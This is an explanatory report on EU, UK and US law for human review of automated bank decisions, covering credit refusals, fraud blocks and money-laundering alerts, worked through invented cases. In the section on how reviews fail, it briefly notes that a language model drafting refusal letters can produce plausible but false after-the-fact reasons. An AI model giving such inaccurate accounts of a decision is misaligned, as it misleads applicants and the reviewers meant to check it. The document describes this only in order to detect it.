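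In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned these short tests into practical questions in a consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). It published the final guidance on 23 July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The consultation questions cover people, technology, process and governance, but they are expressly not a checklist, because the outcome depends on the circumstances of each case. The questions that matter most for the legal classification are about the reviewer's information, understanding, authority and available time, and the timing of the review.

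A reviewer needs access to facts that the algorithm lacks, or at least the freedom to look for them. The Dutch authority gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud, which a person would recognise as a typing error. It also gives the example of an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. If reviewers cannot judge for themselves which information is relevant, as when an underwriter sees only a score and two buttons, the decision may still count as solely automated.

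The reviewer should also have a general idea of how the algorithm reaches its results and be able to make the decision without it. The authority accepts that one person may not have both kinds of knowledge, so a bank could pair an underwriter with a colleague who understands the model.

The authority regards a check at the very end as weaker than earlier involvement, because the algorithm has essentially decided by then. But a thorough analysis before the final decision can still count as meaningful involvement. A bank that reviews only finished recommendations can therefore meet that standard, as long as its underwriters go back to the payslips and the credit file.

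A proper review has no minimum length, since simple decisions take less time than complicated ones. But an underwriter who must review 160 refusals in an eight-hour day has three minutes for each. That may be enough to confirm a recorded bankruptcy, though hardly enough to read a year of account transactions and notice that the software counted a one-off bonus as regular salary.

Formal authority to change the outcome is not enough for real involvement. Poland's public employment services let advisers correct an algorithm that sorted job seekers, but the advisers rarely did so. According to research that the Dutch authority cites, a handbook told them that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned them not to correct profiles "because the Ministry will check it". The European Data Protection Supervisor's report on human oversight uses the same case, and Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS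 Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists heavy workloads, insufficient training and unclear guidance among the causes.

The Dutch authority suggests monitoring how often reviewers reject the algorithm's result, as a starting point for further investigation. This override rate alone is weak evidence of how well reviewers check the results. If underwriters review 1,000 refusals and reverse three, the model may be excellent, or the underwriters may be accepting its results without checking them. If a separate audit shows that correct data would have changed the result in 40 of the 1,000 refusals, the underwriters missed at least 37 of them, and the bank can hardly claim that they considered all the relevant facts.

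These tests measure only how much influence the reviewer has on the decision. A prejudiced underwriter who ignores an accurate score has plenty of influence, so the decision falls outside Article 22 even though the applicant may be worse off. The Dutch authority acknowledges that people have biases an algorithm may lack and that they can struggle to weigh many factors at once. A bank that has satisfied the legal test still needs to find out whether its reviewers improve the decisions.

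Transaction alerts raise a slightly different question, because the software selects cases for analysts without proposing an outcome. In its October 2024 advice on automated decisions, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) accepted automated risk selection without specific legislation if a person then makes a meaningful assessment and the organisation has examined the risk of discrimination beforehand. The advice was about implementing and supervising rules, not about banks in particular, but its logic fits an alert that an analyst investigates properly. It also fits the earlier example in which 96% of alerts were false. If analysts close nearly all the false ones, the bank clearly does not draw strongly on the alert.

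### The fine on Uber

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the largest penalty so far for breaking Article 22. Uber had used software to monitor drivers and deactivate their accounts, and banks do something similar every day. Drivers with deactivated accounts could not earn money through the platform. The case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

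Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers if it suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, temporarily and in some cases permanently. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority classed all of these as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the EDPB.

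Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. It told Reuters that the fine was disproportionate, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes temporary suspensions, and the Dutch authority has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*.

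The finding on temporary suspensions matters more to banks than the dispute about permanent deactivation, and Uber does not seem to contest its facts. A bank's fraud software may block a customer's account on Friday night, and an employee may not look at it until Monday. On the Dutch authority's reasoning, the block would still count as automated despite the employee's review, because nobody had influenced it for two days. The customer may be unable to buy food or pay rent, which is at least as serious as a driver losing a weekend's fares.

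Banks have a better defence than Uber in one respect, because they act under laws against financial crime that may authorise automated decisions, whereas Uber was protecting its own business. Banks also have a good reason to act quickly. A thief can empty an account within minutes, and a customer would not want the bank to wait for an employee to approve the block. For suspected theft, it is probably sensible for a bank to use an automatic block, make a person available soon afterwards, including at weekends, and check its legal basis in advance.

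A bank could also fail to inform its customers, as Uber failed to inform its drivers. When a customer opens an account, the bank can give a general notice that software may suspend accounts. This does not tip anyone off, because it reveals nothing about any one case.

If the courts uphold the fine, its size should get bank boards' attention. PPC Land, a marketing news site, calculates that it is about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%. For a bank with revenue of €5 billion, the maximum would be €200 million.

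### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their purpose and treats those intended to evaluate individuals' creditworthiness or establish their credit scores as high-risk. It requires human oversight of these systems, including the power to disregard an output and to stop the system.

This classification does not depend on who makes the final decision. If an underwriter has real influence over a loan refusal, the refusal falls outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but the scoring system she uses is still high-risk under the AI Act. The Act exempts some systems that perform only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile individuals, as credit scoring does. A bank therefore cannot avoid the Act's high-risk rules by describing its score as only an aid to the underwriter.

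The AI Omnibus, a law that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June 2026, postponed the duties for credit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert. The postponement does not affect Article 22 of the GDPR, so a bank that automatically refuses applicants must already have a legal ground and safeguards.

The Act's creditworthiness category has an exception for AI systems that detect financial fraud. This raises the question of whether the exception also covers money-laundering monitoring, since the two offences differ. Fraud involves deceiving a victim, whereas laundering hides the source of money that may come from crimes without deception, such as drug sales.

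The bank probably does not need the exception, because a system that looks for suspicious payments does not evaluate creditworthiness and so falls outside the category. The Act's high-risk category for law enforcement covers police and similar authorities and those who act on their behalf, but a bank that monitors payments is carrying out its own legal duty. The Act's recitals also exclude administrative analysis by financial intelligence units from the law-enforcement category. It would be odd if the category included the bank's earlier and less consequential sorting.

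The answer changes if the bank reuses the results, for example by feeding the number of past alerts into its credit model. That model is already high-risk, and the bank would have to make sure the alert data are suitable for it. Since most alerts are false, they could lower the scores of many customers who have done nothing wrong.

Article 22 therefore does not cover an AI agent that closes money-laundering alerts, and the AI Act's high-risk duties probably do not either. If a bank must have a person check the agent's work, that requirement has to come from anti-money-laundering law or from the bank's supervisor.

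### Changes to Article 22 in the EU and the UK

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A bank could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. That would largely end the argument about whether automation is "necessary" for a mortgage. The safeguards, including human intervention on request, would remain.

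The proposal has since lost ground. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, began to discuss a compromise text. The first draft appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the campaign group EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). By June, most of the remaining GDPR reforms had moved into recitals and future EDPB guidance, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), whose contributor regretted the retreat.

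According to *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*, by the compliance software vendor iubenda, the Council planned to vote on its negotiating position on 26 June, and the European Parliament was still working on its own. In mid-July, EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) reported that the GDPR part was still before both institutions and that decisions would come after the summer. Banks should base their plans on the existing Article 22. Even if the Commission's version returned, they would still need reviewers for customers who object.

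The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK version with Articles 22A to 22D. The EU bans significant automated decisions unless an exception applies, whereas the UK now generally allows them if the organisation has a lawful basis for using the data and offers safeguards. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

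A UK bank no longer has to show that an automatic loan refusal is necessary for a contract. For refused applicants, the practical difference from EU law is small, because the bank must still tell them about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request.

The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, the organisation must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the outcome, which resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA. Ministers can specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement, so the UK test could become more precise or more lenient than the EU's.

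### Sorting eight bank decisions

The table applies EU law to decisions about individual customers. Courts have not ruled on most of these cases, and the entries on card limits, blocked payments and risk ratings are interpretation. The last column assumes the software counts as AI under the Act, but a simple rule written by an employee would not.

| Decision | Legal or similarly significant effect? | Solely automated? | Consequence under Article 22 | High-risk under the AI Act? |
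|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software refuses a loan at the cut-off | Yes | Yes | The bank needs an exception and must offer safeguards, normally including a person on request | Yes |
| An underwriter signs a refusal without opening the file | Yes | Yes, in substance | Same as for a refusal at the cut-off | Yes |
| An underwriter studies the whole file and refuses | Yes | No | Article 22 does not apply | Yes |
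| Software lowers a card limit | Depends on the size of the cut and the customer's situation | Yes | Same as for a refusal at the cut-off, if the cut is significant | Yes, if the system reassesses creditworthiness |
| Software closes a money-laundering alert | No | Yes | Article 22 does not apply | Probably not |
| Software blocks one payment as suspected fraud | Usually not if the bank releases it within minutes; possibly if it holds up rent for days | Yes, until a person reviews it | The bank needs an exception and safeguards if the effect is significant | No |
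| Software suspends an account after a fraud flag | Yes, on the reasoning in the Uber case | Yes, until a person reviews it | The bank needs an exception, perhaps a law that authorises the decision, and safeguards | No |
| Software raises a customer's money-laundering risk rating | Not by itself; yes if the bank nearly always closes accounts with that rating | Yes | Article 22 may apply to the rating itself, as it did to SCHUFA's score | Probably not |

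## Reviewing a credit refusal

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the second Consumer Credit Directive, sets out what a human reviewer must do when an applicant objects to a credit refusal. EU governments had to write the directive into national law by 20 November 2025, and the rules have applied since 20 November 2026, as Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026) reports.

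Article 18(8) gives a consumer the right to "request and obtain from the creditor human intervention", which means a clear explanation of the creditworthiness assessment, a chance to express a point of view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. Article 18(9) covers what the lender must tell an applicant whom it refuses. The two paragraphs imply, but do not set out, a procedure in which the lender tells the applicant about the refusal and the automated processing, receives the request, explains the assessment, hears the applicant, reassesses, decides and records the result.

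In an invented example, Ana applies for a four-year loan of €12,000 from a bank that requires a minimum credit score of 620. She scores 612, so the software refuses her. A credit reference agency still lists a €900 debt as unpaid, although she repaid it two years ago.

### Which applicants can ask for a person

The right in the Consumer Credit Directive arises when the assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so the directive is much wider. If an underwriter had read Ana's whole file, weighed the score against her income and refused her, Article 22 would not have applied, but she could still have asked for an explanation and a review.

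The directive sets no minimum for how much software must contribute to a decision, so a bank cannot avoid requests for human review by giving its underwriters more influence. Few lenders assess anyone without a computer, so almost every applicant for a loan within the directive's scope has the right to request a review. Sometimes an employee will have made the decision under review. The directive does not require a different employee to review it, but an underwriter who refused an application is unlikely to reconsider it impartially a few days later.

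The directive covers consumer loans of up to €100,000. According to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026), the rules now also cover loans below €200, interest-free instalments and many "buy now, pay later" offers. If software refuses a shop customer a €150 instalment plan, the customer can therefore ask for a person to review the decision. A half-hour review may cost the lender more than it would earn on the plan.

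The directive does not cover loans secured by a mortgage. It also does not cover sole traders who borrow for their business, because it protects only people who borrow for private purposes. Applicants for these loans can still rely on the GDPR if software alone refuses them.

### Telling the applicant and receiving the request

A lender must tell the applicant about a refusal "without delay" and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. Where applicable, it must also tell them that it based the assessment on automated processing, that they have a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the decision.

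Under the directive, the right arises when the assessment "involves" automated processing, but the duty to mention it in the refusal notice arises when the assessment "is based on" such processing. Article 18(8) separately requires that consumers learn of the right, so a lender would be wrong to leave it out of the notice because an underwriter made the decision. Mentioning it in every refusal is simpler and safer.

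Germany's version, published in the country's official law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is more specific. The lender must inform the borrower of the right once the automated processing is complete, whatever the result. If it refuses a loan because of information from a credit agency, it must also disclose that information, the details of the database and the categories of data it considered. In Germany, Ana would learn about the unpaid debt from the refusal itself. The lender must tell German mortgage applicants that it used automated processing, but these paragraphs do not require it to offer them a human review.

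The directive sets no conditions for requesting a review. Ana can write "I want someone to look at this again", and the bank should accept it. Requiring her to give grounds on a form would be premature, since she may not know them until the bank has explained the refusal.

When the request arrives, the bank should retrieve the data, score, model version and policy rules behind the refusal, exactly as they were when it made the decision. If the credit agency has since updated its file, a reviewer who opens the current version may not find the error and will be unable to explain the original decision. Lenders must in any case document and keep the information they used in an assessment.

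### What an adequate explanation contains

The best guide to explaining a credit refusal is the Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached its result, and it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which did not explain the refusal.

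An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied. CK went to court again. A court-appointed expert wanted the company to disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the answer.

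The Court of Justice has held that a lender or scoring company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a form that is concise and easy to understand. The person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard, because most people could not follow them. The company must give this explanation even if its model is complex.

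The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The bank can produce one by changing an input, running the model again and noting the new score. For Ana, an explanation along these lines would probably do:

> Your score was 612, and we require 620. We calculated it from your income, your current debts, the length of your credit history, your recent credit applications and your repayment record. A debt of €900, which the credit agency lists as unpaid, lowered the score most. If the agency had listed it as repaid, you would have scored 641. We refused your application based on the score alone, and no employee had looked at the application.

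The last sentence is there because the directive requires the explanation to cover the risks of the processing and its effect on the decision, as well as its logic. The bank could add that agency data are sometimes out of date, and that a score describes how similar borrowers have behaved and Ana may behave differently.

With counterfactual explanations, the bank chooses which change to mention. Suppose two fewer credit applications in the past six months would have added ten points to Ana's score, taking it to 622. Telling her this would be truthful, but she would then wait six months before applying again, and nobody would discover the false entry. The bank should therefore name the data that lowered the score most, including any negative entries in the credit file, even when a smaller change would have been enough.

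The Court reasoned that people who do not understand the reasons for a decision cannot properly use their right to comment on it or contest it. The bank should therefore explain the decision before it asks for the applicant's side. The directive's right to an explanation is separate from the GDPR rules on solely automated decisions that the judgment interprets, but a lender would struggle to argue that a "clear and comprehensible" explanation can be less clear than the one CK was entitled to.

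Lenders sometimes object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the judgment, a company that believes this must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The Court held that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like Austria's, which generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret. A bank can still withhold its full table of points, but it must give some explanation.

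Germany may have gone further. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditwürdigkeitsprüfung nach CCD II* (2026), a new section of its data protection act gives people a right to know which criteria determine a score and how they are weighted. The article leaves open how far the section covers scores that banks calculate themselves. The consumer federation vzbv (2025) had asked the government to clarify in the official reasons for the bill that explanations must be comprehensible.

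Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives another right to an explanation, for people significantly affected by a decision based on a high-risk AI system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it would add little for Ana. It matters more when an underwriter consults an AI score and then refuses someone a mortgage. The Consumer Credit Directive does not cover that applicant, and Article 22 does not apply because a person really made the decision. Article 86 would give the applicant an explanation but not a review.

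It is less certain when lenders must comply with Article 86. The article is one of the Act's provisions on remedies, so the postponement of the high-risk duties to December 2027 may not cover it. A bank that already explains its consumer-loan refusals could avoid the question by explaining its mortgage refusals too.

### Hearing the applicant and checking the file

Ana replies with a letter from the creditor confirming repayment and a bank statement showing the last instalment. The reviewer checks that the reference number, amount and date match the agency's entry. If they do, the bank can correct its own copy of the data and recalculate the score without waiting for the agency. It should still report the mistake to the agency, because other lenders will use the same file. Ana can also demand a correction from the agency under the GDPR.

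The reviewer has corrected the entry for the debt but has not deleted it, and the new score is 641. Her score might have been different if the debt had never existed, since a debt that someone repaid late may still count against them.

Even if Ana's score passes the cut-off, under Article 18 the lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that she is likely to meet her obligations. The assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about her income, expenses and other financial circumstances, not on credit history alone. So the reviewer also has to check whether Ana can afford the repayments, which a score mostly does not measure. Two people with the same repayment record can have the same score even if one has €900 left at the end of the month and the other has nothing.

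At an interest rate of 7%, Ana's loan would cost about €287 a month. Suppose the bank requires borrowers to have at least €250 left each month after all regular payments. The table shows her budget as she stated it and as it would look if her account statements showed €200 a month in instalments that she had forgotten to mention.

| Per month | As stated | With the extra instalments |
|---|---|---|
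| Net income | €2,600 | €2,600 |
| Rent and living costs | €1,650 | €1,650 |
| Payments on existing debts | €310 | €510 |
| Left before the new loan | €640 | €440 |
| Payment on the new loan | €287 | €287 |
| Left after the new loan | €353 | €153 |

If her statement was complete, the bank can approve the loan. If the extra instalments exist, the bank should not lend her €12,000, even though her score is now 21 points above the cut-off. It could offer €6,000 instead, which would reduce the monthly payment to about €144 and leave her with €296.

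The reviewer should also look for facts that the model cannot take into account, such as a signed contract for a better job, and for signs that the file mixes up two people with similar names. The reviewer should check policy rules separately. If the bank automatically refuses anyone with an unpaid debt, correcting the score would not help Ana until someone also removed the flag that triggers this rule.

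The assessment may not use data from social networks or sensitive data such as health information. This can be awkward when an applicant's explanation includes such data. If she writes that she missed three payments because she was in hospital, the reviewer can probably consider that her income fell for three months and has since recovered, which her payslips would show, but should keep the diagnosis out of the assessment.

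### Deciding and recording the result

The reviewer can approve the loan, offer a smaller one or confirm the refusal. The bank, not the law, sets the cut-off, so a reviewer may approve an applicant who scored 612 if her file shows that she is likely to repay. The law does not allow a reviewer to approve a loan out of sympathy when the file suggests that the applicant is unlikely to repay.

National law has made this limit stricter. German banks could previously grant ordinary consumer loans unless they had substantial doubts about repayment, but now they need a positive forecast of repayment, according to Mittelstand Cafe. In Austria, lending after a negative assessment had only supervisory consequences. The Austrian bar association, the Österreichischer Rechtsanwaltskammertag, noted in its comments on the draft law that the draft would explicitly ban such lending.

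Mistaken approvals can also be expensive. Once the bank has signed the agreement, it cannot cancel it or worsen its terms on the grounds that the bank's own assessment was poor, unless the customer knowingly withheld or falsified information. The bank therefore has good reason to ask Ana for proof that she repaid the debt, but not for new copies of payslips that it checked the week before.

If the bank confirms the refusal, it should give the reason that now applies. For example, if an applicant's score passes after her credit file is corrected but her budget does not, the bank should tell her that the problem was affordability. Otherwise she may keep trying to correct a file that is already right.

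The record should show what the applicant asked for, the explanation she received, her reply, the evidence, the old and corrected data, both scores, the affordability calculation and the reviewer's reasons. It should also give the cause of any error. If Ana's former creditor failed to report her repayment, it may have failed to report other customers' repayments. The bank can search its recent refusals for debts that the same creditor reported as unpaid and contact those applicants, most of whom will never ask for a review.

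### How long a review may take

The directive requires a prompt refusal notice, but neither it nor Germany's new paragraphs on human intervention set a deadline for the explanation or the review. A bank could therefore send Ana's refusal within seconds and take two months to review it, and by then the car she wanted may have been sold.

The GDPR sets a deadline for some reviews. An organisation normally has one month to answer a request under Article 22, and it can take two more months if requests are complex or numerous. This deadline applies to Ana because software alone refused her. If an underwriter had made the decision, she would have a right to a review under the directive, but no fixed date for it.

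It is debatable whether governments could add their own deadline. Mondaq's *Implementation Decree CCD II And Consultation On The Commission Rules* points out that member states may add rules only on matters that the directive does not regulate. One could argue that the directive already regulates the review and omits a deadline on purpose, or that it leaves the timing to each country by not setting one. The second reading seems to fit the purpose of the right better, since a review is of little use if the answer comes too late.

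Countries have also moved at different speeds. Germany published its law in May 2026. Ireland put the directive into effect through regulations that apply from 20 November. Austria did so with a new Consumer Credit Act, according to Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The Consumer Credit Amendment Act* (2026), and Greece with Law 5317/2026, according to Bernitsas' *Greece's New Consumer Credit Framework Is Now In Force* (2026). The Dutch lower house passed its bill only on 6 October, and the bill still needed final approval at the end of that month, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Status CCD II* (2026). The Dutch draft decree contains the same rights to an explanation and a review.

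A bank that lends in several countries would do best to set itself one deadline and print it in the refusal notice. Ten working days should be enough for a case like Ana's, in which the reviewer has to check two documents and a budget.

### The United States requires reasons but not a reviewer

In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and Regulation B sets out the details. A lender generally must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Stating only that the applicant failed to reach the required score or meet the lender's internal standards is not enough. The reasons must also describe factors the lender actually considered.

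As of 2026, applicants still had no general right under the Act or Regulation B to have a person review a refusal. The OCC's AI framework did not create one.

In the United States, Ana would receive a notice that lists an overdue debt as a main reason for the refusal. The Fair Credit Reporting Act would also entitle her to the name of the credit bureau, a free copy of her report and an investigation of the disputed entry. The bureau normally has to finish the investigation within 30 days. She could then apply again with a corrected file. The lender might reopen the old application if she called, but it would not have to.

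The American approach works quite well for correcting a false entry in a credit file, and it has firm deadlines that the European directive lacks. It is much weaker if the data are correct but incomplete. An applicant with a new job that the model does not account for has nothing to dispute with the credit bureau, and no one at the lender has to consider the new job. In the EU, the same applicant can show the employment contract to a reviewer.

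### Three ways to organise the work

Banks can refer borderline scores to an underwriter before refusing, have someone review every refusal, or review a refusal when the applicant asks. How well each option works depends on how many errors it brings to a reviewer and how many of them the reviewer notices.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank refuses 3,000 applications a month, and 150 of them would have succeeded with correct data. It takes 20 minutes to review a file, or 40 if the reviewer also explains the refusal and hears the applicant. Reviewers who see only the file notice half of the errors, because a false entry often looks like a true one, while those who also hear from the applicant notice nine in ten. Of the refused applicants, 500 scored within 20 points of the cut-off, including 50 of the 150. If the bank offers a review on request, 300 people ask for one, including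 45 of the 150.

| Design | Reviews a month | Staff hours | Wrong refusals corrected | Hours per correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline scores, before refusal | 500 | 167 | 25 | 6.7 |
| Every refusal | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75 | 13.3 |
| On request | 300 | 200 | About 40 | About 5 |

Reviewing borderline scores is fairly cheap and can spare an applicant a refusal. But, as with the missing credit limit, a large error keeps the file from reaching the underwriter. If the false entry had lowered Ana's score by 60 points, she would have scored 581, outside the band. Even with her score at 612, the underwriter would have seen an unpaid debt and had no reason to doubt it.

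Reviewing every refusal corrects the most errors in this example, but it takes about seven full-time employees. They may also notice fewer than the estimated half of the errors, because 95% of the refusals are right and such repetitive work carries a risk of automation bias. If the bank saves money by giving them less time for each review, it will still pay for human review but get little of the benefit.

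Review on request takes the least work per correction because applicants with a good case are more likely to ask, and they bring evidence with them. Like the UAE's version, it doesn't help people who don't ask, and they may be the ones who most need help, such as applicants who have trouble reading the language. In *Los derechos del consumidor*, Guillem Izquierdo doubts that the directive's safeguards as a whole will do much for consumers.

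EU lenders must offer a review on request for consumer loans, even if an underwriter has already looked at every refusal, because the assessment still involved automated processing. They can choose whether to add either of the other two arrangements. Referring borderline scores seems a better use of staff than reviewing everything, particularly if the underwriter contacts the applicant before deciding.

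Before it refuses, the bank could also show applicants the negative entries it has found and ask whether they are correct. This is cheaper and needs no reviewer at first. Ana would have spotted the €900 debt immediately. Some applicants would dispute accurate entries, so the bank would have to ask for proof, but it would learn of many errors that no underwriter could find in the file.

### How reviews fail

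The most basic failure is to run the same model again and call it a review. With the same data, Ana scores 612 and is refused again, which shows only that the software is consistent. Running the model with corrected data is a useful part of a review, but it cannot replace the "human intervention" that the directive grants.

A review also fails if the reviewer sees only the score and the cut-off. To help Ana, the reviewer needs the credit file, the documents she sent, the points she lost for each factor and a way to change an input. The bank may have all of this, but not in the system the reviewer uses, so it should check what appears on the reviewer's screen.

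Reasons invented after the decision are harder to detect because they can sound convincing. An employee who has to justify a refusal may look through the file, find that the applicant changed jobs last year and give that as the reason, although it had no effect on the score. A language model that drafts refusal letters can do the same faster. In CK's case, the Viennese court saw clear signs that Dun & Bradstreet's account did not match the facts, because the company had disclosed a good score although the assessment behind the refusal was bad. The Court of Justice left that finding to the Austrian court but held that the company would have to explain any such difference.

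The bank can guard against invented reasons by having the software record which factors lowered the score when it refuses an application. It can also test a stated reason by changing that input and running the original model again. If the letter to Ana had blamed a recent change of job, the bank could enter five years with the same employer. If the score stayed at 612, the stated reason would be false. Without this test, Ana would have kept looking for a steadier job while the €900 debt remained in her file.

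## Reviewing alerts and deciding on a suspicious activity report

An analyst who reviews a money-laundering alert has to judge whether the grounds for suspecting a crime are strong enough that the bank must report them to the authorities. An employee reviewing a refused loan can ask the applicant for evidence, but the analyst works mostly from the bank's own records, and the customer must not find out about the review.

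### What counts as suspicion

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Under its Recommendation 20, countries should require banks to report promptly when they suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that funds come from crime or relate to terrorist financing.

The European Union's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), makes this standard directly binding on banks from 10 July 2027. Until then, banks follow national laws. Under Article 69, a bank must report when it "knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect" that funds or activities are linked to crime, whatever the amount. The duty also covers attempted transactions and suspicions that arise because the bank could not complete its checks on a customer.

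The US standard is nearly the same. In their answers to common questions about these reports, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network and the bank supervisors say that a bank must report a transaction of at least $5,000 if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the customer designed the transaction to evade a reporting requirement (FinCEN, 2025).

Knowledge and suspicion depend on what someone at the bank thinks, while reasonable grounds for suspicion depend on what a sensible person would conclude from the same information. A bank can therefore break the law by failing to suspect. For example, an analyst who closes an alert without opening it suspects nothing, but the bank may still have had reasonable grounds for suspicion.

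An alert rarely contains everything a reviewer needs to decide whether to file a report. Under Article 69, a suspicion can rest on the customer and the other parties, the size and pattern of the transactions, the links between them, where the money comes from and goes, and whether all this fits what the bank knows about the customer. The filter that raised the alert may have tested only the size. FinCEN says, for example, that cash transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. A restaurant that deposits $9,600 every Monday may be structuring its deposits, or it may be depositing its usual weekend takings.

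| | EU regulation, from July 2027 | US rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum amount | None | Generally $5,000 |
| Time to report | Promptly | 30 days after detecting facts that may justify a report, or up to 60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect |
| Who sends the report | The compliance officer | The bank |
| Record of a decision not to report | Required | Not required |

The EU regulation sets no deadline in days for reporting a suspicion, but Article 71 puts some pressure on banks to report quickly. A bank must hold back a transaction that it knows or suspects to be linked to criminal proceeds until it has reported it and followed any instructions from the authorities. If it hears nothing within three working days, it may go ahead after assessing the risks. If the bank cannot hold the transaction, or if holding it would probably hinder efforts to pursue the people behind it, the bank must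 inform the financial intelligence unit immediately after the transaction goes through.

### Whether software can suspect

Suspicion is a state of mind, which software probably lacks, but the duty to report falls on the bank. Under Article 69, the bank must assess transactions against any relevant information it knows or possesses, which would include its software's findings. A queue of 3,000 unread alerts is therefore a legal risk, because some may already give the bank reasonable grounds for suspicion.

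The opposite mistake is to treat the software's output as a suspicion. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, an overview by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes the English case *Tonzip Maritime v 2Rivers*, in which a shipowner refused to unload a Russian company's cargo because screening software had linked the company to a person under sanctions. The court found that the matches did not give the shipowner "reasonable cause to suspect" a breach, partly because the shipowner had not properly considered documents that suggested otherwise. The case was about a sanctions clause in a contract, so it doesn't bind anyone who reports money laundering, but its reasoning applies quite well to an alert that no one has examined.

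It is less clear whether a bank may file a report with no person involved. In the EU, the compliance officer must send it. An officer who let software send reports in her name would arguably satisfy the wording of this rule, but hardly its purpose. Article 76 requires human intervention in certain decisions about customers, but it does not list filing reports or closing alerts among them. It also exempts reports from the customer's right to challenge automated decisions, which suggests that legislators expected software to play some part in reporting.

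US rules require the bank to report suspicious activity but don't specify which employee must do it. FinCEN says its answer about structuring does not conflict with the OCC's Interpretive Letter 1166 or with banks' use of "appropriately tailored automated monitoring systems". Monitoring is different from filing, so a bank that wants to file structuring reports automatically should first study that letter and ask its supervisor.

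Neither the EU regulation nor FinCEN's answers expressly forbid a bank from closing an alert automatically. Under Article 75 of the EU regulation, banks that exchange information about risky customers may share AI-generated information only if the process had "adequate human oversight". This express condition does not apply to AI output that a bank keeps to itself.

A person should decide whether the bank files each suspicious activity report. The customer cannot contest a report, and there are far fewer reports than alerts, so it is practical for a person to decide each one. The case for having a person read every alert is weaker, because most alerts are false alarms and the bank can check a sample of those that software closes.

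### From alert to decision

In an invented example, Marek owns a phone-repair shop whose account normally receives about €6,000 a month. In March, six individuals pay him a total of €38,000, and he sends €36,500 to a company abroad in transfers made within two days of each payment. A rule that detects money leaving an account soon after it arrives produces an alert.

The bank first decides how urgent the alert is, a step called triage. Software can do most of this work by merging duplicate alerts, attaching earlier alerts about Marek and ranking the alerts that result. Article 69 allows banks to prioritise by urgency and risk. But if analysts never reach the end of the queue, low-ranked alerts are in effect closed without a decision. The bank can prevent this by setting a maximum waiting time for every alert, whatever its rank.

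Next, the analyst needs context. Software can fetch the account history, the customer's profile and company records, and draw a diagram of who paid whom, but it may leave out something that matters. Suppose the summary of Marek's account shows only payments above €5,000. The full account also shows eleven smaller payments from the same six people. These add up to another €14,000, and none of them triggered a rule. The analyst will find them only if she can open the full account and has time to read it.

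The analyst can also ask Marek what the payments were for, as banks do in ordinary customer checks, without mentioning the alert. He replies that he buys refurbished phones in bulk for other shop owners, and he sends invoices. She then checks whether the invoices match the payments, whether the six people own shops and whether the foreign company sells phones.

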